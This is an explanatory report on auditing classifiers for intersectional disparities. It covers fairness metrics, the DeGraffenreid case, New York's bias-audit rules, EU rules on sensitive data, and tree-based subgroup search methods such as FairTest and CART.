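# Finding intersectional disparities in classifier outputs without naming the sensitive attributes in advance

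## What is a disparity that appears only in combination?

An intersectional disparity is a difference in treatment between people who share a combination of characteristics, such as women over 60, and everyone else. An auditor who compares women with men, and then old with young, can miss it, because each comparison averages the affected people with others who fare better. The legal scholar Crenshaw (1989) described the problem from American employment cases in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. People who check automated systems that help decide who gets a loan or a job interview now face it too.

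A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A bank might use one to label each loan applicant "will repay" or "will default", based on what it knows about them. A predictor is any recorded characteristic, such as age, income, postcode or sex, that an auditor can use to divide people, whether or not the classifier used it. Some predictors, such as sex and race, are also sensitive attributes, meaning that unequal treatment based on them is legally or morally suspect. A subgroup consists of the people who meet a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "female and over 60". A disparity is a difference in a chosen measure between a subgroup and everyone else, or between subgroups. Whether a disparity is also unfair is a separate legal and moral question.

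An auditor can search for affected subgroups by growing a decision tree. The tree splits people in two by one predictor, for instance at age 60, then splits each part again by whichever predictor best separates the people in it, until a stopping rule applies. Each final part, called a leaf, is a subgroup defined by every condition on the path to it, joined by "and". Trees can serve as classifiers themselves, but an auditor can also grow one over another classifier's logged outputs to see for whom they differ.

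### Measures of disparity

The simplest measure looks only at what the classifier returned. Statistical parity, as Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, defines it, requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Write G for the subgroup and Ŷ = 1 for a positive output, such as an approved loan. The statistical parity difference is then

P(Ŷ = 1 | G) − P(Ŷ = 1 | not G).

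If the bank approves 30% of older women and 50% of everyone else, the difference is −0.20. The formula does not measure whether the decisions were correct. Von Zahn, Hinz and Feuerriegel (2023) point out in *Locating disparities in machine learning* that this is a drawback wherever some link between a sensitive attribute and the outcome is acceptable.

Error rates bring in what actually happened, written Y. A false positive is a case that the classifier labels positive although the truth is negative, and the false positive rate is the share of such errors among all truly negative cases. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels negative:

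FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) and FNR = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1).

The type of error that causes harm depends on the setting. Von Zahn and colleagues cite a medical classifier that mislabelled ill Hispanic women as healthy significantly more often than it did other patients. For a criminal defendant, the harmful error is a wrong "high risk" label.

The gap in either rate is the subgroup's rate minus the rate of everyone else. The absolute odds difference averages the two gaps after dropping their signs:

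½ ( |FPR(G) − FPR(not G)| + |FNR(G) − FNR(not G)| ).

Because the absolute odds difference ignores the signs of the gaps in error rates, an auditor who reads only that figure cannot tell which way the errors run. Von Zahn and colleagues analyze COMPAS, a score that estimates whether an American defendant will reoffend. For African American defendants, they report a false positive rate 0.227 higher than for others and a false negative rate 0.211 lower, which gives an absolute odds difference of 0.219. For the small group of defendants whose race the data give as "Other", the false positive rate is 0.164 lower and the false negative rate 0.282 higher, which gives almost the same figure, 0.223. Yet the score more often wrongly rates African American defendants as likely to reoffend, and more often wrongly rates the "Other" defendants as unlikely to.

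Some classifiers return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label. Such a score S has calibration within a group if it means what it says for that group's members:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G) = s for every score s.

If a score is calibrated for women, 60% of the women who receive a score of 0.6, for example, should turn out positive. If only 45% do, the score overestimates the risk for women, even if it is accurate for the population as a whole. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, an imperfect classifier generally cannot have both calibrated scores and equal error rates, so an auditor has to choose a measure before searching for subgroups.

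### A two-by-two example

The clearest example of a disparity that exists only in combination is artificial. Von Zahn and colleagues created it to test Automatic Location of Disparities (ALD), their tree-based search method. They simulated 10,000 people, drew each person's race and gender from two equally likely values, and added an age between 18 and 90 that did not affect the outcome. The chance of a positive outcome is 0.5 − ρ/2 for people of race 1 and gender 1 and for people of race 2 and gender 2. It is 0.5 + ρ/2 for the other two combinations. ρ sets the strength of the disparity, so at ρ = 0.4 the first two groups have a positive rate of 0.3 and the other two have a rate of 0.7.

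| | Gender 1 | Gender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Race 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both races have a rate of 0.5, and so do both genders. But people of race 1 and gender 1 have a rate of 0.3, while everyone else averages (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.57. The statistical parity difference for this subgroup is therefore about −0.27.

Samples do not come out so evenly. In one random draw that von Zahn and colleagues plot, the rates in the four cells were about 0.70, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.70, and the gaps by race alone and by gender alone were both below 0.01 but not exactly zero. Auditors usually separate gaps like these from real ones with a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true gap. The larger of the two single-attribute gaps was about 0.007. In samples of this size, chance alone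 produces a gap at least that large about half the time, so the p-value is about 0.5 and the gap is not evidence of a true difference. The gap between the lowest cell and everyone else was 0.28, and its p-value is so small that chance is not a plausible explanation.

An auditor who treats every p-value below 0.05 as a discovery will report a disparity in about one in twenty comparisons where none exists. Statisticians call this a false positive, but this report calls it a "chance finding" to distinguish it from the classifier's own errors. Narrow subgroups make the problem worse because they contain few people, so their rates vary widely from sample to sample. Ferrara argues that standard metrics with a fixed threshold often flag small intersectional groups because of noise and overlook real disparities in larger ones.

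### Adding effects, and what remains

The two-by-two example is extreme. To see how it differs from more ordinary patterns, let p₁₁ be the positive rate among people who have both of two characteristics, say Black and female. Let p₁₀ be the rate among those who have only the first, p₀₁ among those who have only the second, and p₀₀ among those who have neither. The interaction contrast is

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

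Kanubala and Valera use this quantity in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* to separate kinds of discrimination. Regrouped as (p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀), it is the effect of the first characteristic among people who have the second, minus its effect among people who do not. If being Black lowers the approval rate by the same amount for women as for men, the contrast is zero. In the two-by-two example it is (0.3 − 0.7) − (0.7 − 0.3), or −0.8.

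The next table sets that example beside two invented ones, on the assumption that the four groups are of equal size.

| Pattern | Rates: both, first only, second only, neither | Gap by first alone; by second alone | People with both against everyone else | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added single effects | 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 | −0.1; −0.2 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | −0.2; −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.4 |
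| Pure interaction | 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 | 0; 0 | −0.27 | −0.8 |

With added single effects, people who have both characteristics fare worst, but only because two separate penalties, of 0.1 and 0.2, add up to the full drop from 0.7 to 0.4. Kanubala and Valera call this multiple discrimination. They call the mixture compounded discrimination and reserve "intersectional" for the pure interaction, in which neither characteristic shows a gap when examined alone. The fourth column does not show which pattern is present, because the subgroup is well below everyone else in all three. Kanubala and Valera tested several existing metrics of intersectional fairness on simulated loan decisions and found them more sensitive to added and compounded effects than to pure interactions.

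The mixture is probably what most people have in mind when they imagine discrimination against a subgroup. Only one of the four groups is disadvantaged, but both single comparisons show a gap because that group pulls down the average of each larger group it belongs to. The gaps are small if the subgroup is small, but they disappear only if the rates in other groups offset them. This happens in the pure interaction, where people with neither characteristic have the same low rate as people with both.

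That requirement makes exact pure interactions hard to find outside simulations. Kanubala and Valera illustrate their narrow definition with a hiring study by Weichselbaumer, in which applicants with Turkish names received fewer interview invitations than applicants with German-sounding names, and Turkish applicants who wore a headscarf received even fewer. But the penalty for a Turkish name alone is a single effect, so the study looks more like a mixture under the formula.

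The cancellation also depends on the proportion of each race in each gender. Suppose that in the two-by-two example 80% of race 1 had gender 1, while race 2 stayed evenly divided. The average for race 1 would drop to 0.38, while the average for race 2 would stay at 0.5. Comparing the races alone would then reveal a disparity, although nobody's chances had changed.

Whether a contrast appears can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose each characteristic divides a person's odds of approval by three, so that odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 for people with one characteristic and 1 to 1 for people with both. The two effects simply multiply on the odds scale, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.9, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, which give a contrast of −0.1. Kanubala and Valera's simulation adds up the effects and then converts the total into a probability with a curved function, so setting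 the interaction term to zero does not guarantee a zero contrast in the resulting rates. Small contrasts therefore call for some caution. This problem does not affect a pattern like the two-by-two example, because the gender gap there changes direction from one race to the other, and no change of scale can remove that reversal.

None of the three patterns is Simpson's paradox, which von Zahn and colleagues invoke to explain why disparities can stay hidden. In Simpson's paradox, an overall gap disappears or reverses when an analyst divides the data by a third characteristic, because the groups differ in their make-up. For example, women might have the same admission rate as men in every university department but a lower rate overall, if a larger share of them apply to departments that reject most applicants. In the two-by-two example, the genders have the same racial make-up, and the overall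 gap is zero only because two gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

### *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*

The court case that usually introduces this subject is less clear-cut than the tables. Five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis assembly plant. During a recession, the company had laid off its most recently hired workers first, as its union agreement required. That rule did not mention race or sex. According to Crenshaw, General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoffs. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority system carried the effects of past discrimination into the present, since Black women could not build up seniority while the company refused to hire them.

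In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), a federal district court in Missouri ruled for the company without a trial. It held that the plaintiffs could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". General Motors had employed women, all of them white, for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Because it had employed women, the court saw no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. The court dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another suit against the same employer. When the plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim, the court replied that Congress had shown no intention of protecting new classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

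An appeals court upheld the result on the seniority claim in 1977, but for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just ruled that the Act protects genuine seniority systems even when they prolong discrimination that predates it. Crenshaw notes that other courts, including a federal appeals court in *Jefferies v. Harris Community Action Association* (1980), did not share the district court's view of combined claims and accepted that the Act protects Black women as such.

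Crenshaw objected that the ruling measured sex discrimination by what happened to white women and race discrimination by what happened to Black men, so Black women were protected only as far as their experience matched one or the other. She illustrates intersectionality with traffic at a crossroads, where a person can be hit by a car from any direction or by several at once. The concept includes harms that comparisons by race or sex alone would detect, as well as harms they would miss. Crenshaw says Black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women, sometimes the same as Black men, and often both together. Sometimes they face discrimination as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". In statistical terms, the concept covers single effects and added effects as well as interactions.

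In a second case from the article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), an appeals court refused to let a Black woman represent all the women at her company because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. She had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone. There were so few that two promotions to supervisor would have brought them up to their expected share, and the court did not accept so small a shortfall as a disparity. Unlike the court in *DeGraffenreid*, which ignored the subgroup, this court recognised it, but the subgroup was too small for her to prove a disparity.

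The record does not support the simpler version of the General Motors story that writers on machine learning tend to tell, in which the disparity is a pure interaction. In von Zahn and colleagues' version, the company hired many Black men for the production line and many white women as clerks, so there was no discrimination by race alone or by gender alone, but it hired almost no Black women, and a lawsuit followed. In the record, the suit attacked the layoffs, with the earlier refusal to hire as background. The court did not find that the plant was free of race discrimination, but sent that question to a parallel suit, *Mosley v. General Motors Corp* (1980), in the United States District Court, E. D. Missouri. Crenshaw reports that the plaintiffs in that suit won part of their claim, though the case did not deal with the seniority system. The St. Louis plant also kept women of every race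 off the assembly line until May 1970, which is a disparity by sex alone.

At General Motors, Black women therefore most likely faced a disadvantage of their own on top of others that they shared with Black men and with white women. Crenshaw's article doesn't give hiring rates for the four groups, so the contrast can't be calculated from it. Von Zahn and colleagues cite this history as the motivation for their two-by-two simulation, but they simulate a different pattern. If race 1 and gender 1 stand for Black women, then race 2 and gender 2 stand for white men, and the simulation gives both groups the same low rate of 0.3.

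## Why not name the sensitive attributes beforehand?

The women who sued General Motors could name the affected subgroup because they belonged to it. An auditor who receives a file of predictors and outputs usually has no such lead. Auditors ordinarily list some groups first, such as women, people over 60 and Black women, and then test each for a disparity. Advocates of automated search raise several objections to these lists, which vary in strength, and some also apply to automated search.

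### The number of possible subgroups

The most familiar objection is that no list can be complete. Von Zahn and colleagues give the example of a US lender, for which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would require an auditor to inspect nine sensitive attributes. They suppose that each attribute has five levels, such as five age bands. If a subgroup can either fix one level of an attribute or accept any level, each attribute has six options, which gives 6⁹ subgroups, or about 10 million.

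The number is much larger if a condition can combine levels, as in "under 30 or over 60". Five levels form 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty sets, one of which contains all five and so means "any". Nine attributes then give 31⁹ subgroups, or about 2.6 × 10¹³. Von Zahn and colleagues give this formula but report a result of about 38 × 10⁹, which is too small by a factor of almost 700. Their figure equals (2⁴ − 1)⁹, or 15⁹, so they seem to have used four levels instead of five.

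They conclude that an exhaustive search is impractical. That is right for 2.6 × 10¹³ tests, which would take about ten months at a million tests a second, but doubtful for 10 million, which would take ten seconds.

The more serious problem is that there are too few people to fill the subgroups. Each person belongs to 2⁹ = 512 of the 10 million subgroups, because each of the nine conditions can match either that person's own level or "any". A dataset of 10,000 people can therefore fill at most 5.12 million subgroups, many of which would contain only one person. *Intersectional Unfairness Discovery* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses about 200,000 photographs of faces and 20 yes-or-no attributes. These attributes have 2²⁰, or about a million, complete combinations, so at least four in five must be empty.

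A minimum group size removes the smallest subgroups, but the number remaining still grows quickly with the number of predictors. In *FairTest*, Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) counted the subgroups with at least 100 members and at most five conditions in an American census dataset. They found 84,000 with 15 predictors, and more than 200 million after adding shuffled copies of existing predictors to reach 40.

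These counts rule out a complete list, but a short list is still possible. Somebody has to choose the few dozen groups on it, and the other objections concern that choice.

### Cut-offs for age and other continuous predictors

An auditor who wants to test "older people" has to choose the age at which that group begins. A poor choice can hide a large disparity, as in one of von Zahn and colleagues' simulations. They spread ages evenly from 18 to 90 and give people in a middle band a better chance of a positive outcome. If the band runs from 42 to 66 and the advantage is 0.2, the positive rate is about 0.63 inside the band and 0.43 outside it, leaving aside the effect of race that they also simulate. Three auditors who draw the line at different ages would find the following.

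| Groups compared | Positive rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 54; over 54 | 0.50; 0.50 | 0 |
| Up to 60; over 60 | 0.52; 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 42 to 66; everyone else | 0.63; 0.43 | 0.20 |

The cut at 54 divides the favoured band in half, so the two sides have the same average. The cut at 60 shows about a quarter of the true gap.

Ages from 18 to 90, in whole years, can be split at 72 different cut-offs or grouped into 2,701 different bands of consecutive ages. An auditor could test ten-year bands instead of one cut-off, but each band would contain fewer people. If a law protects people above a certain age, it is sensible to test that age, but a classifier's outputs don't necessarily change there.

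### New York's prescribed categories

Von Zahn and colleagues also call choosing groups by hand "highly subjective and prone to manipulation", since an auditor can leave out a group on purpose. One remedy is to let a regulator write the list, as New York City did for hiring software in Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The law prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published information about the audit.

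The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lists the required groups in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An independent auditor must calculate a selection rate for each sex, for each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each of the 14 combinations of the two. To get an "impact ratio", the auditor then divides each rate by the rate of the most selected category, rather than by the rate for everyone outside the subgroup.

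DCWP illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a tool that screens résumés. Some of them appear below.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

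The comparison by sex shows almost no sign of a problem. But the ratio for Native American women is under four-fifths, the threshold below which a difference in hiring rates is generally treated as discriminatory in the United States. This figure is based on 17 people, and if the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

The rule also lets the auditor exclude a category from the ratios if it has less than 2% of the data. In the example, three of the 14 combined categories are that small, including Native American women. Without them, the lowest ratio is 0.806, for Black men, which is just above four-fifths. The auditor must justify each exclusion and still publish the category's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio.

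The example also appears to contain an error. The table by race lists 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, of whom the tool selected 204, and an impact ratio of 0.97. The Hispanic or Latino men and women in the combined table total 395 applicants and 172 selections, which would make the ratio about 0.84. The other racial categories match across the two tables, as do the totals by sex, so the mistake is probably in the table by race.

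A prescribed list of categories prevents an auditor from quietly dropping Black women, but it also means that every audit can miss the same disparities. New York's list does not include age, so the required calculations could fail to reveal that a tool rejected older women. An audit can also combine records from several employers that use the same tool, which may dilute a disparity at one of them. The ratios exclude people whose sex or race is unknown, although the auditor must report how many there are. In the résumé example, there are 250, or about 9% of everyone the tool assessed.

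In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

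### Disparities outside the protected categories

Some disparities follow characteristics that a legal list would be unlikely to contain. Tramèr and colleagues describe how Staples, an American office retailer, often gave online discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's store. Low-income customers generally lived farther from those stores, so they tended to pay more, although the pricing algorithm did not use income. New York's categories for hiring tools include neither income nor distance to a store.

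In medicine, Tramèr and colleagues built a model that predicted hospital visits from insurance claims. It was accurate overall, but its errors were concentrated among elderly patients, especially those with certain existing illnesses. Xu and colleagues argue that auditors of a diagnostic system should consider tumour size and the number of lesions along with sex, race and age. A list of protected groups would omit these clinical predictors, even though a diagnostic error can be just as dangerous for a patient with an unusual tumour as for a patient from a minority. Finding such a group does not settle the moral question of whether it deserves protection.

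This is a strong objection to relying on a legal list alone, but automated searches do not always avoid such lists. By default, von Zahn and colleagues' software for ALD scans only the predictors that common legal frameworks treat as sensitive, and users can narrow the selection further. With that setting, the auditor still names the attributes beforehand and leaves only the combinations and cut-offs to the search. To find a disparity by tumour size or distance to a shop, an auditor would have to supply those predictors.

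### Missing data and European law

An auditor cannot test directly for racial disparities if nobody has recorded race. A search can partly help, because it may find a disparity in a recorded predictor that is related to the missing attribute. For example, it might show that applicants from certain postcodes fare badly. The auditor would then need other information to learn whether the pattern follows ethnicity, income or something else. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that developers who lack sensitive attributes could use census data as a substitute, or have a trusted outside body collect the attributes from users.

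EU data protection law restricts the collection of some of these attributes by giving extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Sex and age are not among them, so an auditor must meet extra conditions to look for a disparity against women of a particular ethnic origin, but not to look for one against older women. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) examines the conflict between data protection and non-discrimination law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their datasets for bias. Article 10(5) of the original Act therefore allowed them to use special-category data in exceptional cases.

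That provision no longer exists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it and inserted a broader one, Article 4a. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Under the new article, the provider of a high-risk system may process special-category data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if all of these conditions hold:

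- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the provider applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- The provider controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality have it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
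- The provider's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

A second paragraph extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers) and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the possible bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The paragraph expressly creates no duty to look for bias. In its explanation, the European Union gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits, where bias can keep certain groups from public services.

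In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the strict necessity test, as National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps it. The duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In late 2026, providers of these systems are therefore allowed to use sensitive data but are not yet required to examine their datasets.

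Article 4a does not mention search methods, but its conditions probably suit a fixed list better than an open-ended search. A provider with a reason to suspect ethnic bias can explain in its records why it needs data on ethnicity. The provider would find it harder to justify also collecting data on health, religion and political opinions just to see whether a search finds something. The condition on other parties could also hinder outside auditors, whichever method they use.

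### The advantages of a short list

A short list of subgroups makes it easier to detect a real disparity. When auditors run many tests, they need a stricter threshold for each one to keep chance findings rare. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. This gives a threshold of about 0.0036 for New York's 14 combined categories and 0.000000005 for 10 million subgroups. Compared with testing the 14 categories, testing 10 million subgroups requires roughly three times as many people in a subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. Testing 2.6 × 10¹³ subgroups requires between five and six times as many.

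Correcting for many subgroup tests makes disparities considerably harder to detect, though less so than the number of tests might suggest. Methods such as ALD avoid much of this problem by testing only the subgroups that a search has already picked out, but the search uses up part of the data. Very small groups are hard to measure with either approach.

An auditor who fixes the list before seeing the outputs also cannot choose groups to suit the result, so the objection about manipulation applies mainly to lists that auditors write for themselves or revise afterwards. Searches can be manipulated too, because the person who runs one chooses the predictors, the minimum group size and the measure of disparity, and could adjust them until an embarrassing subgroup disappears. Publishing those settings in advance would reduce the risk, as it does for a list.

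Legal duties are another reason to keep the list. An employer in New York has to publish ratios for the prescribed categories even if a search finds a worse disparity in another group. A finding about a recognised group is also easier to use in a complaint than one about, say, married applicants aged 37 to 44 in two postcodes.

A medical study offers some evidence that a short list of sensitive attributes can be useful if it includes their combinations. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, trained models to predict which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. They used 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 to a Boston children's hospital. They then corrected the models' calibration either for race, ethnicity and gender separately or for their combinations. At the first hospital,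 the average calibration error across the combined groups was 0.083 without correction, 0.074 after the separate corrections and 0.065 after the combined one. At the children's hospital, the figures were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

Much of the benefit at the children's hospital came from the single attributes, and the combinations added less. But the study measured errors only in groups defined by the listed attributes, so it does not show how much a wider search would have found. The method also ignored groups that made up less than 0.1% of the sample. American Indian or Alaska Native patients accounted for only 28 visits to the children's hospital, too few for separate corrections for boys and girls.

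### FairTest fixes the attribute and searches for the context

An auditor can also combine the two approaches by naming the sensitive attribute and letting an algorithm find the circumstances in which it matters most. Tramèr and colleagues designed FairTest to do this. Its user sorts the predictors into three types. Protected attributes, such as race or income, are those whose effect the user wants to test. Contextual attributes, such as state or occupation, divide people into subgroups. Explanatory attributes are those the user accepts as reasons for different treatment.

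FairTest splits the data and grows a "guided" decision tree on one part. For each protected attribute, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Measure the association between the protected attribute and the output among all the people in the current group.
2. Divide the group by each contextual attribute in turn, and measure the association again inside every part. A categorical attribute produces one part for each value, and a continuous one produces two parts on either side of a threshold.
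3. Ignore any division in which no part has a stronger association than the whole group. For each of the others, average the association over the parts, and choose the division with the highest average.
4. Repeat the process in each part. Stop when no division raises the average above the group's own association, when a group has fewer than 100 members, or when its description has five conditions.

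The program then tests the resulting subgroups on data it did not use to grow the tree, correcting for the number of tests. It reports a subgroup only if the association is stronger there than in the larger groups that contain it.

Tramèr and colleagues applied FairTest to a simulation of Staples' pricing, with about a million customers generated from census data. Nationally, 6% of people with incomes below $50,000 received the higher price, as did 6% of people with higher incomes. An auditor who had listed only "low income" in advance would therefore have seen almost no disparity. But the higher price went to 8% of lower-income and 4% of higher-income white people in California, and to 4% of lower-income and 1% of higher-income Black men in New York State. The tree produced 224 subgroups, of which 100 passed the statistical test and 21 reached the final report.

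In another experiment, the researchers planted disparities in ten randomly chosen subgroups of a simulated population. FairTest reliably found strong disparities that affected a few hundred people, missed many weak ones in small subgroups, and reported none besides those planted. On the census data, it found disparities about as large as those from a random sample of all possible subgroups, while examining a quarter to an eighth as many.

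The explanatory attributes help with cases like university admissions. In the half of the 1973 Berkeley admissions data that FairTest used for testing, the university admitted 32% of women and 48% of men. When the user names the department as an explanatory attribute, FairTest compares applicants within each department, and the overall difference is no longer significant. The only department with a significant gap admitted 85% of women and 63% of men. The user still has to decide whether choice of department is an acceptable explanation.

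Von Zahn and colleagues object that tools such as FairTest can only confirm or reject disparities that the user has already defined. This is true of the protected attribute, but FairTest finds the contexts itself. It can even detect the pure interaction in the two-by-two example if the user names gender as the protected attribute and race as a contextual one. FairTest's usual measure, normalised mutual information, is 0 when gender gives no information about the outcome and 1 when it gives as much as possible. It is 0 in the whole population but about 0.12 within each race, so the tree splits the population by race.

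FairTest's tree can miss more complicated patterns. If the gender gap appeared only in certain combinations of race and age, and cancelled out within every race and every age group, no first division would increase the association and the tree would stop immediately. FairTest also cannot report a disparity unrelated to the attributes the user chose to protect. Conditional Bias Scan, a later method, has the same restriction because it also fixes a protected class. Tramèr and colleagues intended FairTest for honest developers who have data on the sensitive attributes and want to find problems in their own systems.

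## How does a decision tree divide people into subgroups?

Unlike FairTest's tree, an ordinary decision tree doesn't need a sensitive attribute named in advance and treats sex, age, postcode and every other predictor alike. Statisticians call its repeated splitting recursive partitioning. According to *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014), Morgan and Sonquist published the first such algorithm, called Automatic Interaction Detection, in 1963.

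In an audit, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a target, which is a number for each person that the tree should explain, such as whether the classifier made an error.
2. Put everyone in one group, the root.
3. Score each predictor by how strongly it is related to the target within the group.
4. Choose a predictor and a cut that divides its values in two, such as "60 or under" and "over 60".
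5. Divide the group, and repeat steps 3 and 4 in each part.
6. Stop when a stopping rule applies, and read each leaf's conditions as a rule.

A node is any group in the tree, from the root to the leaves. The search is greedy, meaning it picks the division that looks best at each node without considering later divisions. Because each person ends up in exactly one leaf, the subgroups never overlap. For example, a tree with a leaf for women over 60 cannot also have a leaf for everyone in a postcode that includes some of those women.

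### Choosing the target

The target determines which kind of disparity the tree can find. Suppose a classifier gives a defendant a risk score of 0.7 and labels everyone above 0.5 "high risk", but this defendant does not reoffend. An auditor could use any of these targets.

| Target | Value for this defendant | Meaning of the average in a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Output, Ŷ | 1 | Share of people labelled high risk |
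| Error, 1 if Ŷ differs from Y | 1 | Error rate |
| Squared loss, (Y − S)² | 0.49 | Size of the score's mistakes, whatever their direction |
| Residual, Y − S | −0.7 | Whether scores are too low (positive) or too high (negative) |

Residuals of opposite sign cancel, so a leaf's residuals can average zero even when it contains large mistakes. An auditor who cares about false positives can keep only the people whose true outcome is negative and fit the tree to the classifier's output. Neher and Wolfson (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that measures of this type leave fewer people to search.

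In *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025) note that once each person has a loss, ordinary tree software can divide people into subgroups. This doesn't work for measures that have no value for a single person, such as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For such measures, they calculate the measure separately on the two sides of each possible cut and compare the results.

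### Older women among 1,000 people

Suppose an auditor has records of 1,000 people, with 250 in each combination of sex and age group, where "older" means over 60. The classifier is wrong for 30% of older women and for 10% of the people in each of the other three combinations. The tree's target is whether the classifier was wrong for each person.

| Group and predictor | Error rates | Chi-squared |
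|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by sex | Men 10%, women 20% | 19.6 |
| Everyone, by age | Younger 10%, older 20% | 19.6 |
| Women, by age | Younger 10%, older 30% | 31.25 |
| Men, by age | Younger 10%, older 10% | 0 |

The chi-squared statistic compares the actual counts with those expected if the predictor made no difference. In that case, 75 of the 150 errors would be expected to affect women, but 100 do. For errors and correct decisions in each sex, the difference between the actual and expected counts is squared and divided by the expected count. These four results add up to 19.6, and chance alone would produce a total at least that large in about 1 in 100,000 samples.

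If the tree divides people by sex first, it then divides the women by age and does not divide the men. The second split is stronger, although it involves only half as many people, because the first compares men with a mixture of younger and older women. Comparing older women with everyone else would give a chi-squared of about 59, but the tree cannot make that comparison in one step because each split uses a single predictor.

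Sex and age tie at the root, so chance decides which comes first. One extra error about a younger woman would put sex ahead, and one about an older man would put age ahead, even though neither group has a raised error rate. If the tree splits on sex first, its leaves are men, younger women and older women. If it splits on age first, they are younger people, older men and older women. Older women have their own leaf either way, but an auditor who took the first split for the main problem would blame sex in one sample and age in the next. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning*, by Strobl, Malley and Tutz, lists the confusion of single effects with interactions as a common mistake in using these methods.

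A predictor that doesn't appear in the tree may still be related to the classifier's output. If two predictors largely coincide, such as being over 65 and receiving a pension, a split on one leaves little for the other to explain, so the tree may include only one of them, or neither. Loh calls this problem masking.

### CART and its preference for predictors with many cuts

The best-known version of the algorithm is Classification and Regression Trees (CART), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in 1984. *Recursive Partitioning and Regression Trees* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2026) implements most of it as free software. At each node, CART tries every cut on every predictor and keeps the one that makes the two parts purest. A part is pure if the classifier was right about everyone in it, or wrong about everyone. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, 2p(1 − p), where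 p is the group's error rate. The index is 0 in a pure group and highest when the classifier was wrong about half the group.

The Gini index is 0.255 for all 1,000 people, 0.18 for the men and 0.32 for the women. Splitting by sex lowers the average index to 0.25, a gain of 0.005. Splitting the women by age gains 0.02. For a yes-or-no target, the chi-squared statistic of a two-way split equals the gain times the number of people in the node, divided by the node's Gini index. At any one node, ranking two-valued predictors by gain, as CART does, therefore gives the same order as ranking them by chi-squared.

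CART compares the best result for each predictor, so a predictor with more possible cuts has more chances to produce a good result by chance. Loh explains that an ordered predictor with n distinct values has n − 1 possible cuts, and an unordered one with m categories can be divided in 2^(m−1) − 1 ways. That gives one division for two categories, seven for four and about 563 trillion for 50.

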